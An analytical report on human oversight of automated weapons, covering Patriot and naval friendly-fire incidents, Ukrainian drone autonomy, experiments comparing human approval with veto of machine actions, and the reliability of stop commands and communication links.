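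The software had classified the track by its flight path and the missing reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The inquiry thought criteria based on what Iraq actually had would have been much narrower.

The battery received no reply for two reasons. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The aircraft could also have answered a simpler, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. It therefore lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown a friendly aircraft returning.

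The inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. It concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives a decision time of under ten seconds. The inquiry's figure deserves more weight, since the board had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from both sides, whereas Hawley mentions his only in passing. The difference matters because the crew could have asked the neighbouring battery a question in a minute, but probably not in ten seconds.

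### The F/A-18, April 2003

Commanders now wanted a second look before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby. The computer could still decide to engage, but nothing would fire until someone brought a launcher back to ready. This improvised a human approval step for a system designed to fire unless someone stopped it, but the order to bring a launcher to ready, which gave that approval, sounded like an order only to prepare.

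On 2 April the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, apparently because of interference between radars. In Hawley's account, the tactical director at battalion headquarters told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He wanted them to prepare, but he either did not know or had forgotten that they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first launcher to become ready fired.

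The interceptor was a PAC-3, which destroys its target by flying into it and switches on its own seeker as it approaches. There was no missile to intercept, and the seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* recounts that he detected it and tried to dodge it. His father, who had flown in combat in Vietnam, said he did not hold the young soldiers responsible, according to a December 2004 newspaper report reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

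There was still a chance to abort after the launch. An Army board of inquiry decided that the tactical director had enough evidence to do so, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley thought this was hindsight. He doubts that the launch crew ever knew they had engaged an aircraft, because the display had shown it as a ballistic missile and they had learned to trust the display.

### Which mode each battery was in

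Published accounts disagree about whether the battery that shot down the Tornado fired automatically. Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) state that the shootdowns happened in automatic mode, and FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the Tornado battery was in "autonomous mode". The British summary also calls the battery's operation autonomous, but uses the word to mean that the battery was working without a direct connection to its headquarters. It states that the crew launched the missile and had about a minute to decide whether to, which suggests that the machine did not fire by itself. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a military news release, reports that US Central Command's investigators also concluded that the crew fired. Scharre states most explicitly that the battery was in semi-automatic mode and that an operator authorised the engagement.

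Two other sources leave some doubt. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, described Patriot's operating protocol in the war as "largely automatic", without giving the mode of either battery. Hawley blames reliance on automatic mode for both losses but doesn't say outright how the Tornado battery was set. His phrase for the later case, "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode", suggests an explanation. Crews may have been able to choose automatic mode for one kind of target, so a battery might fire by itself at ballistic missiles but still need a person's approval to shoot at an anti-radiation missile.

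The evidence therefore suggests, though not conclusively, that a human approved firing on the Tornado. There is little doubt about the F/A-18, because Hawley and Scharre agree that the batteries were in automatic mode and that the order to ready the launchers caused them to fire.

### How often Patriot was wrong

US Patriot units carried out eleven engagements in the 2003 war. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of these successful and the ninth probably successful. The other two hit friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of the engagements were wrong. In the model from the previous section, negation would still be the better choice at that rate as long as a wrong shot did less than four and a half times the harm of letting a missile through.

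However, the results differed by type of target. Nine of the ten shots at supposed ballistic missiles were right, but the only shot at a supposed anti-radiation missile was wrong. One case is very little evidence, but it is consistent with the inquiry's criticism of the broad criteria and supports choosing a separate default for each kind of target.

The conditions in which Patriot operated mattered at least as much. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war and Patriot engaged nine real missiles, so there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile it engaged. The board pointed out that, with about 60 batteries operating, there were millions of occasions on which one might detect a friendly aircraft, and even a tiny error rate could produce a shootdown. The encrypted identification system had performed badly in exercises before the war, and the board was puzzled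 that nobody had fixed it.

Hawley reports that prewar tests had shown Patriot's software misclassifying targets, and that developers did not fully correct the problem or make sure operators knew about it. Training consisted largely of drills that a crew could perform perfectly without learning to question a symbol on the display. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that the system was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard.

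Scharre takes some comfort in people's ability to halt the system after it had gone wrong. A Patriot with no operators might have kept repeating the Tornado error until it ran out of missiles. He has a point, but ten days passed between the two losses, and the precaution commanders took after the Tornado loss contributed to Lieutenant White's death.

### What changed afterwards

After the second loss, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission from an Air Force controller. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get that permission, so in practice the order took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more missiles at the areas Patriot was defending. The Air Force still had to authorise any Patriot shot when Hawley wrote in 2017.

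The British inquiry's reviewer recommended that every aircraft check its identification equipment with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of failure. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control of Patriot. The Army changed the software, added checks to the decision to fire, and began teaching crews how to question a classification. After deciding that two people in a van were no longer enough, the Army also tried a larger control room at battalion level, similar to the one on a Navy Aegis cruiser.

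These changes helped less than the Army had hoped. In a 2006 test of the new software, soldiers again shot down simulated friendly aircraft, and Hawley's team found that the conditions that lead to such errors were common. Scharre wrote in 2016 that the Army had since corrected the problems. In 2017, Hawley acknowledged the improvements but said that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the test script. Training was barely longer than before, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became experts. Hawley was closer to the tests, so his account is safer to rely on. In his view, a badly trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic, whatever mode it is set to. Laboratory studies of attention give this view some support.

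### When people approved the shot

In 2003, a Patriot missile crew in the Iraq War accepted the system's mistaken classification of a British Tornado jet as a missile and shot it down, killing both airmen. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes misread correct data from the ship's Aegis system and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. People in the ship's operations room mistook the scheduled airliner for an F-14 fighter, and some reported that it was descending towards them. It did not answer the ship's radio warnings. Captain Will Rogers authorised the launch of two missiles less than four minutes after he first heard that the aircraft might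 be a threat. All 290 people aboard the airliner died.

The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, recovered the data Aegis had recorded, which showed the aircraft climbing steadily, as an airliner would after take-off. The investigators concluded that under stress the crew had unconsciously fitted what they saw and heard to the attack they expected. A firing rule based on height and heading might have done better that morning, but it could as easily have gone wrong on another. The case shows that requiring a person's approval does not always prevent this kind of error, even when the correct information is on board. Hawley later searched Patriot's human-factors documents for lessons from the Vincennes and found no mention of it.

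A more recent case involved both an approval and a missing veto. Just before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18 fighters returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking the ships. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) draws on the Navy's 152-page investigation. A data link that shares the positions of friendly aircraft had failed for about three hours that evening, the identification equipment had been faulty for weeks, and people aboard the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the first jet appeared aboard the cruiser as a Houthi anti-ship missile. The jet's two crew members ejected moments before the missile struck, and survived. The other missile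 passed a plane-length or two behind the second jet.

Investigators called the captain's decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent" (Breaking Defense, 2025) and also blamed the crew's excessive reliance on the ship's technology. The U.S. Navy's summary listed a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser among the causes, meaning that too few people challenged the mistake.

The strike group also had a battle watch captain who could have negated the engagement. A voice on the radio told the ship to stop shooting at them, but for almost five minutes the watch captain gave no order to break off, hold fire or cease fire. Both missiles were fired within about a minute, so a late order could not have saved the first jet. It would have protected the crew of a third jet, which the Gettysburg had targeted but did not fire on. Command by negation failed between people here in much the way it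 can fail with a machine. The person with the veto learned of the error from its consequences, and then needed minutes to make sense of them.

One recent shootdown may not belong in this group. On 2 March 2026, local time, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during the war with Iran, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defences, which suggested a repeat of the earlier Patriot errors. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* has since reported that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot may have fired the missiles, in which case a human triggered each launch.

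### Ukraine in 2025 and 2026

Ukraine has strong reasons to want weapons that need fewer people. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief reports that Russia's elite drone unit, Rubicon, hunts Ukrainian drone operators, and that one brigade lost up to 70 per cent of its operators in a week. Many front-line units have little more than half their authorised strength. The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants to move operators off the battlefield and eventually to make drones fully autonomous.

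That is an ambition, and the systems Ukraine has in service are more limited. According to the article, full autonomy is still rare, and drones mostly use software to steer through jamming, avoid collisions or guide themselves over the last stretch of an attack. Ukrainian officials have also celebrated ground robots that held front-line positions for 45 days. People controlled those robots remotely, so their performance is not evidence of how well supervision of an independent machine works.

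Terminal guidance steers a drone over the last stretch to its target, where jamming gets worse and the pilot most needs the video. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen while the link still works, and software follows the image of that vehicle and flies the drone towards it. If jamming then cuts the link, the drone finishes the attack alone.

A drone of this kind starts under active approval, because a person has picked the target, but by the end nobody can stop it. Suppose it loses contact 500 metres from its target, a truck carrying soldiers, while flying at 25 metres per second. For the last 20 seconds, the pilot can't abort if the software switches to an ambulance next to the truck, or if the soldiers climb out with their hands up. This delegates much less to the machine than using a Harpy does, but a commander who counts on being able to call off the drone can lose that ability to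 jamming without warning.

Defence against drones is closer to the older naval pattern. The Cipher Brief describes Octopus, a Ukrainian drone that intercepts Russian drones in mid-air, as designed to work without a person approving each interception. The argument for this, as for Patriot's automatic mode, is the threat of mass attacks. A mistaken interception will usually do less harm, because most of what flies at a drone's height and speed has nobody aboard. The article cites no source for how Octopus operates, so its description is best read as what the designers intend, not as evidence of how crews use the interceptor in combat or how often it has hit the wrong aircraft.

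Ukraine's Avengers software puts the heaviest load on human review, though it fires no weapons itself. It searches video from drones and cameras for Russian equipment and can identify up to 12,000 targets a week, according to the same article. People confirm each target and decide what to attack, so this is active approval. Spread evenly over day and night, 12,000 targets a week is about one every 50 seconds. With two analysts always on duty, each would have about 100 seconds per target; with ten, each would have a little over eight minutes. But targets arrive in bursts, so during the busiest hours of an offensive an analyst would have far less time to look at a blurred vehicle under a tree and decide whose it is.

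## How well do people catch machine errors when they can only stop them?

In the loss model, a veto led to less harm than required approval when the people with the veto were attentive and the people approving were careless, so the choice between them depends partly on how well people review actions under each. Researchers have measured this mainly with simulated drones programmed to make mistakes. People who had to approve each action usually caught somewhat more mistakes than people who could only stop or correct them. These experiments are small, though, and others show that approval can also fail badly.

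### Experiments that compare approval with negation

In *Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022), Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues had 41 people each supervise four simulated drones. More than half had never used a drone. The drones searched a desert town and photographed the soldiers they found. At the end of each five-minute mission, the participant picked a route free of enemies for a supply convoy.

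Every participant worked under four conditions. Under manual control, the participant labelled each photographed soldier as friendly, enemy or neutral. With advice, the drone suggested a label and the participant entered one. With consent, the drone filled in the label and the participant confirmed or changed it. With veto, the drone labelled the soldier and filed the picture by itself, and the participant could open the file and correct it. In every mission the drones overlooked two of 26 targets. Except under manual control, they also mislabelled two of the 24 they found, so they were about 92 per cent reliable at both finding and labelling targets. Participants knew to expect about one mistake in ten.

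| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 61 | 61 | 54 | 53 |
| Distress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Participants who chose a wrong route | 4 of 41 | None | 1 of 41 | 2 of 41 |

Accuracy was higher, and workload and stress were lower, under consent and veto than under manual control or advice. The small differences between consent and veto could be due to chance. But participants left more wrong labels uncorrected under veto than under advice or consent. Under veto they also found fewer of the targets the drones had overlooked than under advice, consent or even manual control, where they did all the labelling themselves.

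The overall score hides how few errors people corrected, because the drones found and correctly labelled 22 of the 26 targets on their own. A participant who never touched the controls under veto would have scored about 85 per cent. The actual score of 88.5 per cent means that people corrected roughly one of the four errors in each mission. Several thought they were doing better than that, and said the veto condition gave them more time to watch the camera feeds and catch wrong labels. Others disliked "not having any control and just reviewing", and participants rated consent the most effective condition.

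Rebensky and colleagues use "veto" to mean a correction made after the machine has acted, which is level 7 on the ten-level scale. Their version of level 7 was mild, because a wrong label did no harm if it was corrected before the convoy left. Participants had no countdown to hurry them, but they also had none to draw their attention to a particular decision.

Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) used a countdown in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*. Twelve people, most of them US Air Force officers or officer cadets, each supervised four armed drones through two half-hour sessions, one busier than the other. For three of them, the software armed and fired the weapons by itself. Up to 30 seconds before each action, a box with a timer appeared, and the participant could cancel the action. The other nine gave every firing order themselves.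 Three of these nine worked from a plain table of times, three from a coloured timeline, and three from a timeline that also recommended ways to spread out the work.

The errors in this experiment came from changed orders. Occasionally a red message, with a sound, announced that a target was no longer to be attacked, and the participant had to keep the drones from attacking it. The veto group earned the best overall score but destroyed more forbidden targets than either timeline group. The group with the plain table destroyed the most. The twelve participants made only eight such errors in total, far too few to tell the groups apart statistically, and seven of them came in the busy sessions. No group simply approved or refused the machine's proposed shots, so the experiment compares negation with human control more than with approval.

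How the veto group cancelled attacks is more informative about vetoes than the error counts are. The group correctly cancelled an attack 13 times, but used the veto box for only five of them. The other eight times, they deleted the target from the drone's plan, which took more steps. They had read the message, worked out what it meant for the mission and acted before the countdown ran out, but a supervisor who has only a stop button can't change the plan this way.

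Ruff, Narayanan and Draper had found a clearer advantage for approval in 2002. Each participant supervised several simulated vehicles in a search for targets, with automation that was about 95 per cent reliable. Management by consent clearly outperformed both manual control and management by exception, according to *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016). The usual explanation is that manual control gave people no relief from the workload, while management by exception left them too little involved to notice trouble.

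Mitchell and colleagues expected the same pattern but did not find it. Their worst performers were the people who received recommendations, an intermediate level of help. The display highlighted busy periods far ahead, and participants kept trying to rearrange the whole schedule while drones that needed immediate attention waited. Any result for "approval" or "veto" therefore depends partly on the screen's design, and a different design could easily reverse a difference as small as the one between 89.1 and 88.5 per cent.

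### When people approve the wrong action

Experienced people also approve actions they should refuse. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents. In each descent, either the instruction from air traffic control contained conflicting goals or the cockpit computers were about to carry it out incorrectly. The pilots could refuse the proposed action, but they often failed to notice the problem, especially under time pressure, and let the action go ahead. They were most likely to miss a computer's mistake when the computer did more than they expected.

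Olson, by then a US Air Force major, explained this kind of miss in a 2001 review, *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*. The review argues that pilots of highly automated aircraft no longer scan all their instruments, but check the ones they expect to change. When a pilot enters a new landing runway, for example, some flight computers also delete the altitude limits entered earlier for the descent. The pilot sees that the runway has changed and doesn't notice the missing limits. Pilots can miss an error even when they look in the right place. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly 25 per cent of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was crowded with similar numbers.

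These pilots pressed the approval button without knowing everything they had agreed to, so the benefit of approval depends on whether the request shows everything the machine is about to do. Negation does not solve this problem, since an unnoticed deletion goes ahead under negation as well. Olson also notes that as computers took over direct control of the aircraft, pilots made fewer wrong control movements but more often failed to step in when they should have.

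### How many machines one person can watch

The number of machines matters at least as much as the arrangement. Porat and colleagues worked with experienced military drone operators in a simulated control room, and separated two jobs that are often both called "supervising". One is watching a drone's condition, such as its engine and communications. The other is using the drone for a task, such as following a car.

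Five operators did the first job. A single operator, using a paper checklist and seeing one drone on the screen at a time, found watching five drones exhausting within an hour. The researchers then improved the display in steps, marking each reading as normal, doubtful or faulty and finally giving each drone a single icon on a map. After that, one operator could watch about 15 drones efficiently, but operators felt they were losing control when the researchers added a seventeenth.

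The second job was much harder. Ten operators each tried to use three drones to guard a building, track a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline. Only three finished with any success, and the other seven gave up. In later trials, better tools made three drones manageable for one person. With four, operators felt lost, and some stopped looking at one of the video feeds.

The study's figure of 15 does not apply to weapons. The operators in that half of the study were watching for readings outside a normal range, which the software marked for them. A person with a veto over an attack has to judge whether the object on the screen is a legitimate target, which is much closer to the task that people could manage with two or three drones. In the experiment by Mitchell and colleagues, one participant who lost track of events left a drone circling for more than seven minutes, and it missed all three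 of its remaining targets.

### Why supervisors miss errors

People get worse at noticing rare events the longer they watch for them, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, studied it for the Royal Air Force, which wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines. Volunteers in his experiments, published in 1948, spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps and pressed a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 15 per cent of the jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter after that. Modern missile-defence operators also have to wait for something that rarely happens, though their task is otherwise very different.

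People miss targets more often when targets are rare, even if they aren't tired. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching cluttered images missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. A better machine makes fewer errors, so its supervisor becomes worse at spotting them. As automation becomes more reliable, the person supervising it becomes less likely to notice critical information and step in effectively, a broader problem that van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) call the automation conundrum in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*.

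Automation bias, by contrast, affects people who are alert and looking at the problem. They rely on the machine's answer instead of finding out for themselves. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, asked 73 students to choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 150 missions, with advice from software that was wrong one time in five. The students knew it could be wrong and had up to 24 seconds to check. They still leaned towards agreeing with it, and they were no more accurate on high-risk missions, where a mistake could lose them more of a cash bonus.

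Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn examined who is most prone to this bias in a 2024 study of national security decisions, which tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, sometimes with advice from an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. If the same holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could leave them more trusting than no course at all. However, the participants were members of the public, and their task did not involve firing a weapon.

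People who hand over a task also lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. In a 1995 experiment by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, participants made navigation decisions for a car journey with different amounts of help from a computer, which then broke down. Those who had let the computer decide everything understood the situation less well than those who had worked without it, and took longer to make their first decision alone.

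Mitchell and colleagues found that their veto group understood the present situation better than any other group, apparently because the software had taken over the routine work of firing and left them time to look around. This seems to contradict Endsley and Kiris, but the findings can both be true, because relief from work helps people who were overloaded to begin with, and Endsley and Kiris gave their participants much less to do. Mitchell's veto group was no better than the others at predicting what would happen next. For a veto, prediction matters more, because the supervisor has to recognise that an action will be wrong before it starts.

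### Most stops will be mistaken

Even an alert supervisor with a good display faces a problem of arithmetic. Suppose that one in 1,000 of a machine's intended actions is wrong. The supervisor stops 90 per cent of the wrong actions, and mistakenly stops 5 per cent of the right ones. This would be an excellent performance. The students in the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues rejected between 8 and 12 per cent of the software's correct advice. Over 100,000 actions, the results are:

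| | Stopped | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Right actions | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 stops are justified, which is 1.8 per cent. Right actions so outnumber errors that stopping even a small share of them produces far more mistaken stops than justified ones. For half the stops to be justified, the supervisor would have to cut her false alarms from 5 per cent of right actions to about 0.09 per cent while still catching nine errors in ten. Requiring a second person to agree to each stop would help, if that person judged independently and equally well. Together they would make 81 justified stops and about 250 mistaken ones, so roughly a quarter would be right. But two people who look at the same display rarely judge independently, because a misleading symbol misleads them both.

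Mistaken stops also do harm. In the loss model, each justified stop prevents the harm *W* of a wrong action, and each mistaken stop causes the harm *M* of failing to carry out a right one. With about 55 mistaken stops for every justified one, the supervisor does more good than harm only if *W* is more than about 55 times *M*. In the parked truck example, *W* was 200 times *M*, so her veto is well worth having. In the example of the missile heading for the ship, *W* was only four times *M*, so her veto would make the ship less safe than if the machine acted alone. That remains true if one action in 100 is wrong, as the example assumed, because she would then make five or six mistaken stops for each justified one.

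When a machine is nearly always right, a supervisor can sensibly choose to stop only its most blatant errors. She will then let more of the doubtful ones through, and an investigator who later looks at one of them may call her complacent. Some of what looks like automation bias could therefore be a fair judgement about a reliable machine. But she makes the same judgement when the machine starts to fail repeatedly, and by then it is wrong.

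### Deciding when to step in

Supervisors who suspect a problem still have to decide when to intervene. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, explored this in air traffic control in the late 1990s, when planners wanted pilots to choose their own routes and controllers to step in only for exceptions. They gathered four working controllers, an airline pilot and a flight dispatcher around a mock radar display, taught them the proposed rules, and gave them an invented incident. In it, an aircraft that had just reported starting a climb lost its radio and stopped reporting its height as rush-hour traffic approached.

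One controller wanted to take charge of every approaching aircraft at once. The others objected that this would be chaotic. They then considered taking over only the aircraft in front, but that would mix controlled and uncontrolled traffic in the same space, which could be worse. A general warning would have helped little because nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do. Finally, they asked whether they had to do anything, and left the problem to the pilots.

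Dekker and Woods describe a double bind in which a controller who steps in early has little evidence to justify the disruption, and one who waits for evidence runs out of time. Experience doesn't fully solve this, because stepping in early also removes the proof that it was necessary. An automatic alarm doesn't remove the problem, because someone must still decide when it should go off, and it tends to do so either too early to mean much or too late to help. The study involved six people with no time limit and did not measure accuracy, so it can't show how often controllers would have chosen badly. It does show experienced people with full authority to step in persuading themselves not to.

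Stress can also narrow people's attention. Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, report an experiment in which a conflict arose between an operator and a partly autonomous vehicle. The operators persisted with what they were already doing and focused on one part of the task. A supervisor needs a veto when the machine does something she did not want, so she could react the same way just when she has to reconsider.

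### What helps, and how much

The best-supported remedy is a better display, at least when the supervisor needs to see a simple fact. In the trials by Porat and colleagues, operators with the original display took an average of three minutes to notice that a drone had left its route. With a single icon for each drone and an alert, they took five seconds. A graph of each reading over time helped them trace the cause of most faults in under five minutes instead of about 13, but they spent more time investigating and could watch only ten drones instead of 15. Only five people took part, and they repeated the task with each new version. They may therefore have improved with practice, though practice can hardly explain a drop from three minutes to five seconds.

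Showing people the machine's reasoning has had more mixed results. Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments and found that this generally improved situation awareness and performance without adding to workload. Their favourable conclusion covers people who respond to a machine's proposals or supervise it with the power to act, but not people who only monitor it.

In the more recent experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, some advice came with a display of how the software had scored each vehicle and which conditions it had taken into account, so that a careful student could find its mistakes. With this display, the 73 students in the first experiment accepted correct advice 92 per cent of the time instead of 88. They did not become better at rejecting wrong advice, and their tendency to agree with the software grew stronger. In a second experiment, 88 students also accepted more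 of the correct advice when they had the display. The researchers' earlier work is more encouraging, and when they pooled all their experiments of this kind, the fuller display did improve accuracy. But a supervisor with a veto needs to recognise wrong actions, and an explanation that mainly makes people agree would be of little help.

Letting people ask for an explanation did not solve this. The students asked for the fuller display on only 41 per cent of missions, although they lost nothing by asking, and they were no more accurate than when the researchers chose for them. In the first experiment they asked more often on missions they expected to be difficult. This saves effort, but it makes them less likely to have the explanation when the machine makes a mistake on a mission that looks easy.

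Planting test errors makes errors less rare for the person watching. Airport security systems insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, so that screeners see threats more often than passengers carry them. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that short bursts of searching with frequent targets and immediate feedback reduced misses when targets became rare again. A navy could similarly put false tracks on a display during quiet watches, with the missiles disconnected from those tracks. It would have to make sure that nobody dismissed a real airliner as another test.

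Mackworth also found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up the performance of their first half-hour. This schedule requires at least twice as many trained people for each post. Every change of watch also brings in someone who has not followed the last half-hour's events, which would matter little when watching a pointer on a dial but a great deal for a supervisor who needs to remember which helicopter has just taken off.

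Giving each person fewer machines does not always help. Porat and colleagues compared three operators sharing three drones with one operator who flew all three with special tools. The team missed 1 per cent of the vehicles entering and leaving a building, while the lone operator missed 3 per cent. But the team reported the same vehicle more than once in 25 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent for the lone operator, and took 13 minutes to settle into the mission, compared with three and a half. With two drones, a pair of operators did no better than one person with the tools, and found the work almost boring. Extra people therefore need clear rules about who watches what. For weapons, they also need to know which of them should give the order to stop.

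Some experimental evidence suggests that practising manual control helps people catch automation failures. In an experiment published in 1996, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people monitor an automated engine display while doing other flight tasks. Some participants took over the engine task for ten minutes midway through, then handed it back. Afterwards they detected significantly more automation failures than participants who had left the automation running throughout. Such practice is easy to arrange for drone operators. It is less useful for systems that intercept supersonic missiles, because nobody can do that by hand.

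A system can also confuse people if it asks for approval of some actions but carries out others unless stopped. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes experiments at the US Air Force Research Laboratory in which participants assigned jobs to drones and then planned their routes. People worked faster when both tasks had a similar level of automation. When one was highly automated and the other was not, they made mode errors, meaning that they acted as if the machine were in a different setting. An Airbus crashed near Strasbourg in 1992 after its crew tried to enter a gentle glide path while the autopilot was in another mode, in which the same number set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute.

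Sorting a machine's actions into classes with different defaults has many advantages, but operators can forget which default applies. Confusion about the system's mode contributed to the Patriot shootdown of an F/A-18 in 2003. A designer who mixes approval and negation should probably keep the classes few and show the default beside each action, so the operator doesn't have to remember it.

### From the laboratory to a crew in combat

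Across the experiments, approval works better than veto when a person has time to look, the number of requests is manageable and each request shows what could be wrong. Having to respond draws her attention to each action, so she catches errors she would not have looked for. The advantage shrinks or disappears when requests arrive too fast. Approval also takes time that the supervisor could have spent watching everything else, which is probably why Mitchell's veto group understood the current situation so well.

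Command by negation works better when people are already overloaded and most of the machine's actions are right. It can also help when the supervisor's attention is more useful on the overall plan than on each shot. But the supervisor still has to check what the machine does. In another of the experiments that Ruff and Calhoun describe, participants took longer to plan routes when the software did more of the work, because they were verifying its imperfect suggestions. A veto window only long enough for a quick glance would have expired before they finished.

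It is unclear how far these results apply to a warship or an air-defence battery, because most of the participants were students or other volunteers with an hour or two of training. Professional crews know their equipment better, and several people may look at the same contact and challenge one another. But expertise does not fully protect against mistakes, as the Boeing pilots and the experienced drone operators showed. Fear, noise, lack of sleep and the consequences of a mistake are also hard to reproduce in experiments. Students who risked part of a 30-dollar bonus were not under the same pressure as an officer who might shoot down an airliner or lose her ship. That pressure could make her more careful or make her fire sooner.

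The experiments differ from real operations even more in their error rates than in their participants. Rebensky's drones made four mistakes in five minutes, and the advice in the experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues was wrong once in every five missions. Participants in either one soon learned what a mistake looked like and expected another. At one error in 1,000, a student who took 30 seconds over each mission would need more than 80 hours to see ten errors, which no volunteer will sit through. People miss more of what they seldom see, so supervisors in these experiments probably catch a larger share of errors than crews would with a mature weapon. The armed forces could measure the crews' share themselves by inserting test errors at a realistic rate over months of ordinary watches and recording how many the crews stop in time.

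## Will the stop command reach the machine and be obeyed?

A supervisor who decides in time to stop a machine still depends on equipment to stop it. The command may have to pass through a console, a transmitter, a satellite, a receiver on the machine and a switch that disables the weapon. If each of these five works 99 per cent of the time and they fail independently, the command gets through about 95 per cent of the time. A supervisor who catches 90 per cent of wrong actions would then prevent only about 86 per cent of them. The figure may be lower, because a fault that makes the machine act wrongly, such as a damaged power supply, can also disable its receiver.

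Crews seldom use the stop, so it can break without anyone noticing. Safety engineers estimate the chance that such a device will fail when needed as roughly λ*T*/2, where λ is the rate at which hidden faults arise and *T* is the time between tests. If a hidden fault arises every ten years on average, a stop tested once a year has about a 5 per cent chance of failing when needed, and one tested monthly has about a 0.4 per cent chance. The test has to cover the whole chain from console to missile, because a lit lamp on the console does not show that the missile would abort.

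### When the link fails

Distance delays the stop command. A signal takes a quarter of a second to travel the roughly 72,000 km up to a geostationary satellite and back down. The video has to reach the supervisor before she can send her command, so the two trips take about half a second, and processing the video can bring the total to a second or two. In two seconds, a munition diving at 40 metres per second moves 80 metres closer to its target.

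An enemy can also attack the link. Jamming blocks the command with radio noise. Spoofing imitates a genuine signal, for example to give a drone a false position or to send a forged stop that disarms a ship's defences. Secret codes protect against forged commands, but a genuine stop then fails if the sender and the machine have different codes. Crews do make mistakes with codes. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had not loaded the codes for one of its identification signals.

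Links can also fail without enemy action. Jeans (2026), in *Exclusive-Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX*, reports that an outage of the Starlink satellite network in August 2025 left two dozen uncrewed US Navy boats adrift off California for almost an hour. In tests that April, the network had trouble carrying the data needed to control many vehicles at once, according to NDTV's *Starlink Outage Hitting US Drone Tests Exposes Pentagon Dependence On SpaceX*. Machines that share one network can therefore all lose contact with their supervisors at once.

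Designers have to decide in advance what a machine will do when it loses contact. The main choices are:

| What the machine does | Where it suits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Halts | Boats and ground vehicles that can safely stay where they are | It may drift into danger or fall into enemy hands, and an aeroplane can't halt |
| Returns to base | Aircraft with enough fuel and reliable navigation | It may never arrive, or an enemy may follow it home |
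| Continues | Surveys, or missile defence when waiting would be fatal | Nobody can correct a mistake |
| Continues only against targets a person has already chosen | Short attacks on targets that are unlikely to change, as with some Ukrainian drones | Nobody can call off the attack if civilians arrive |

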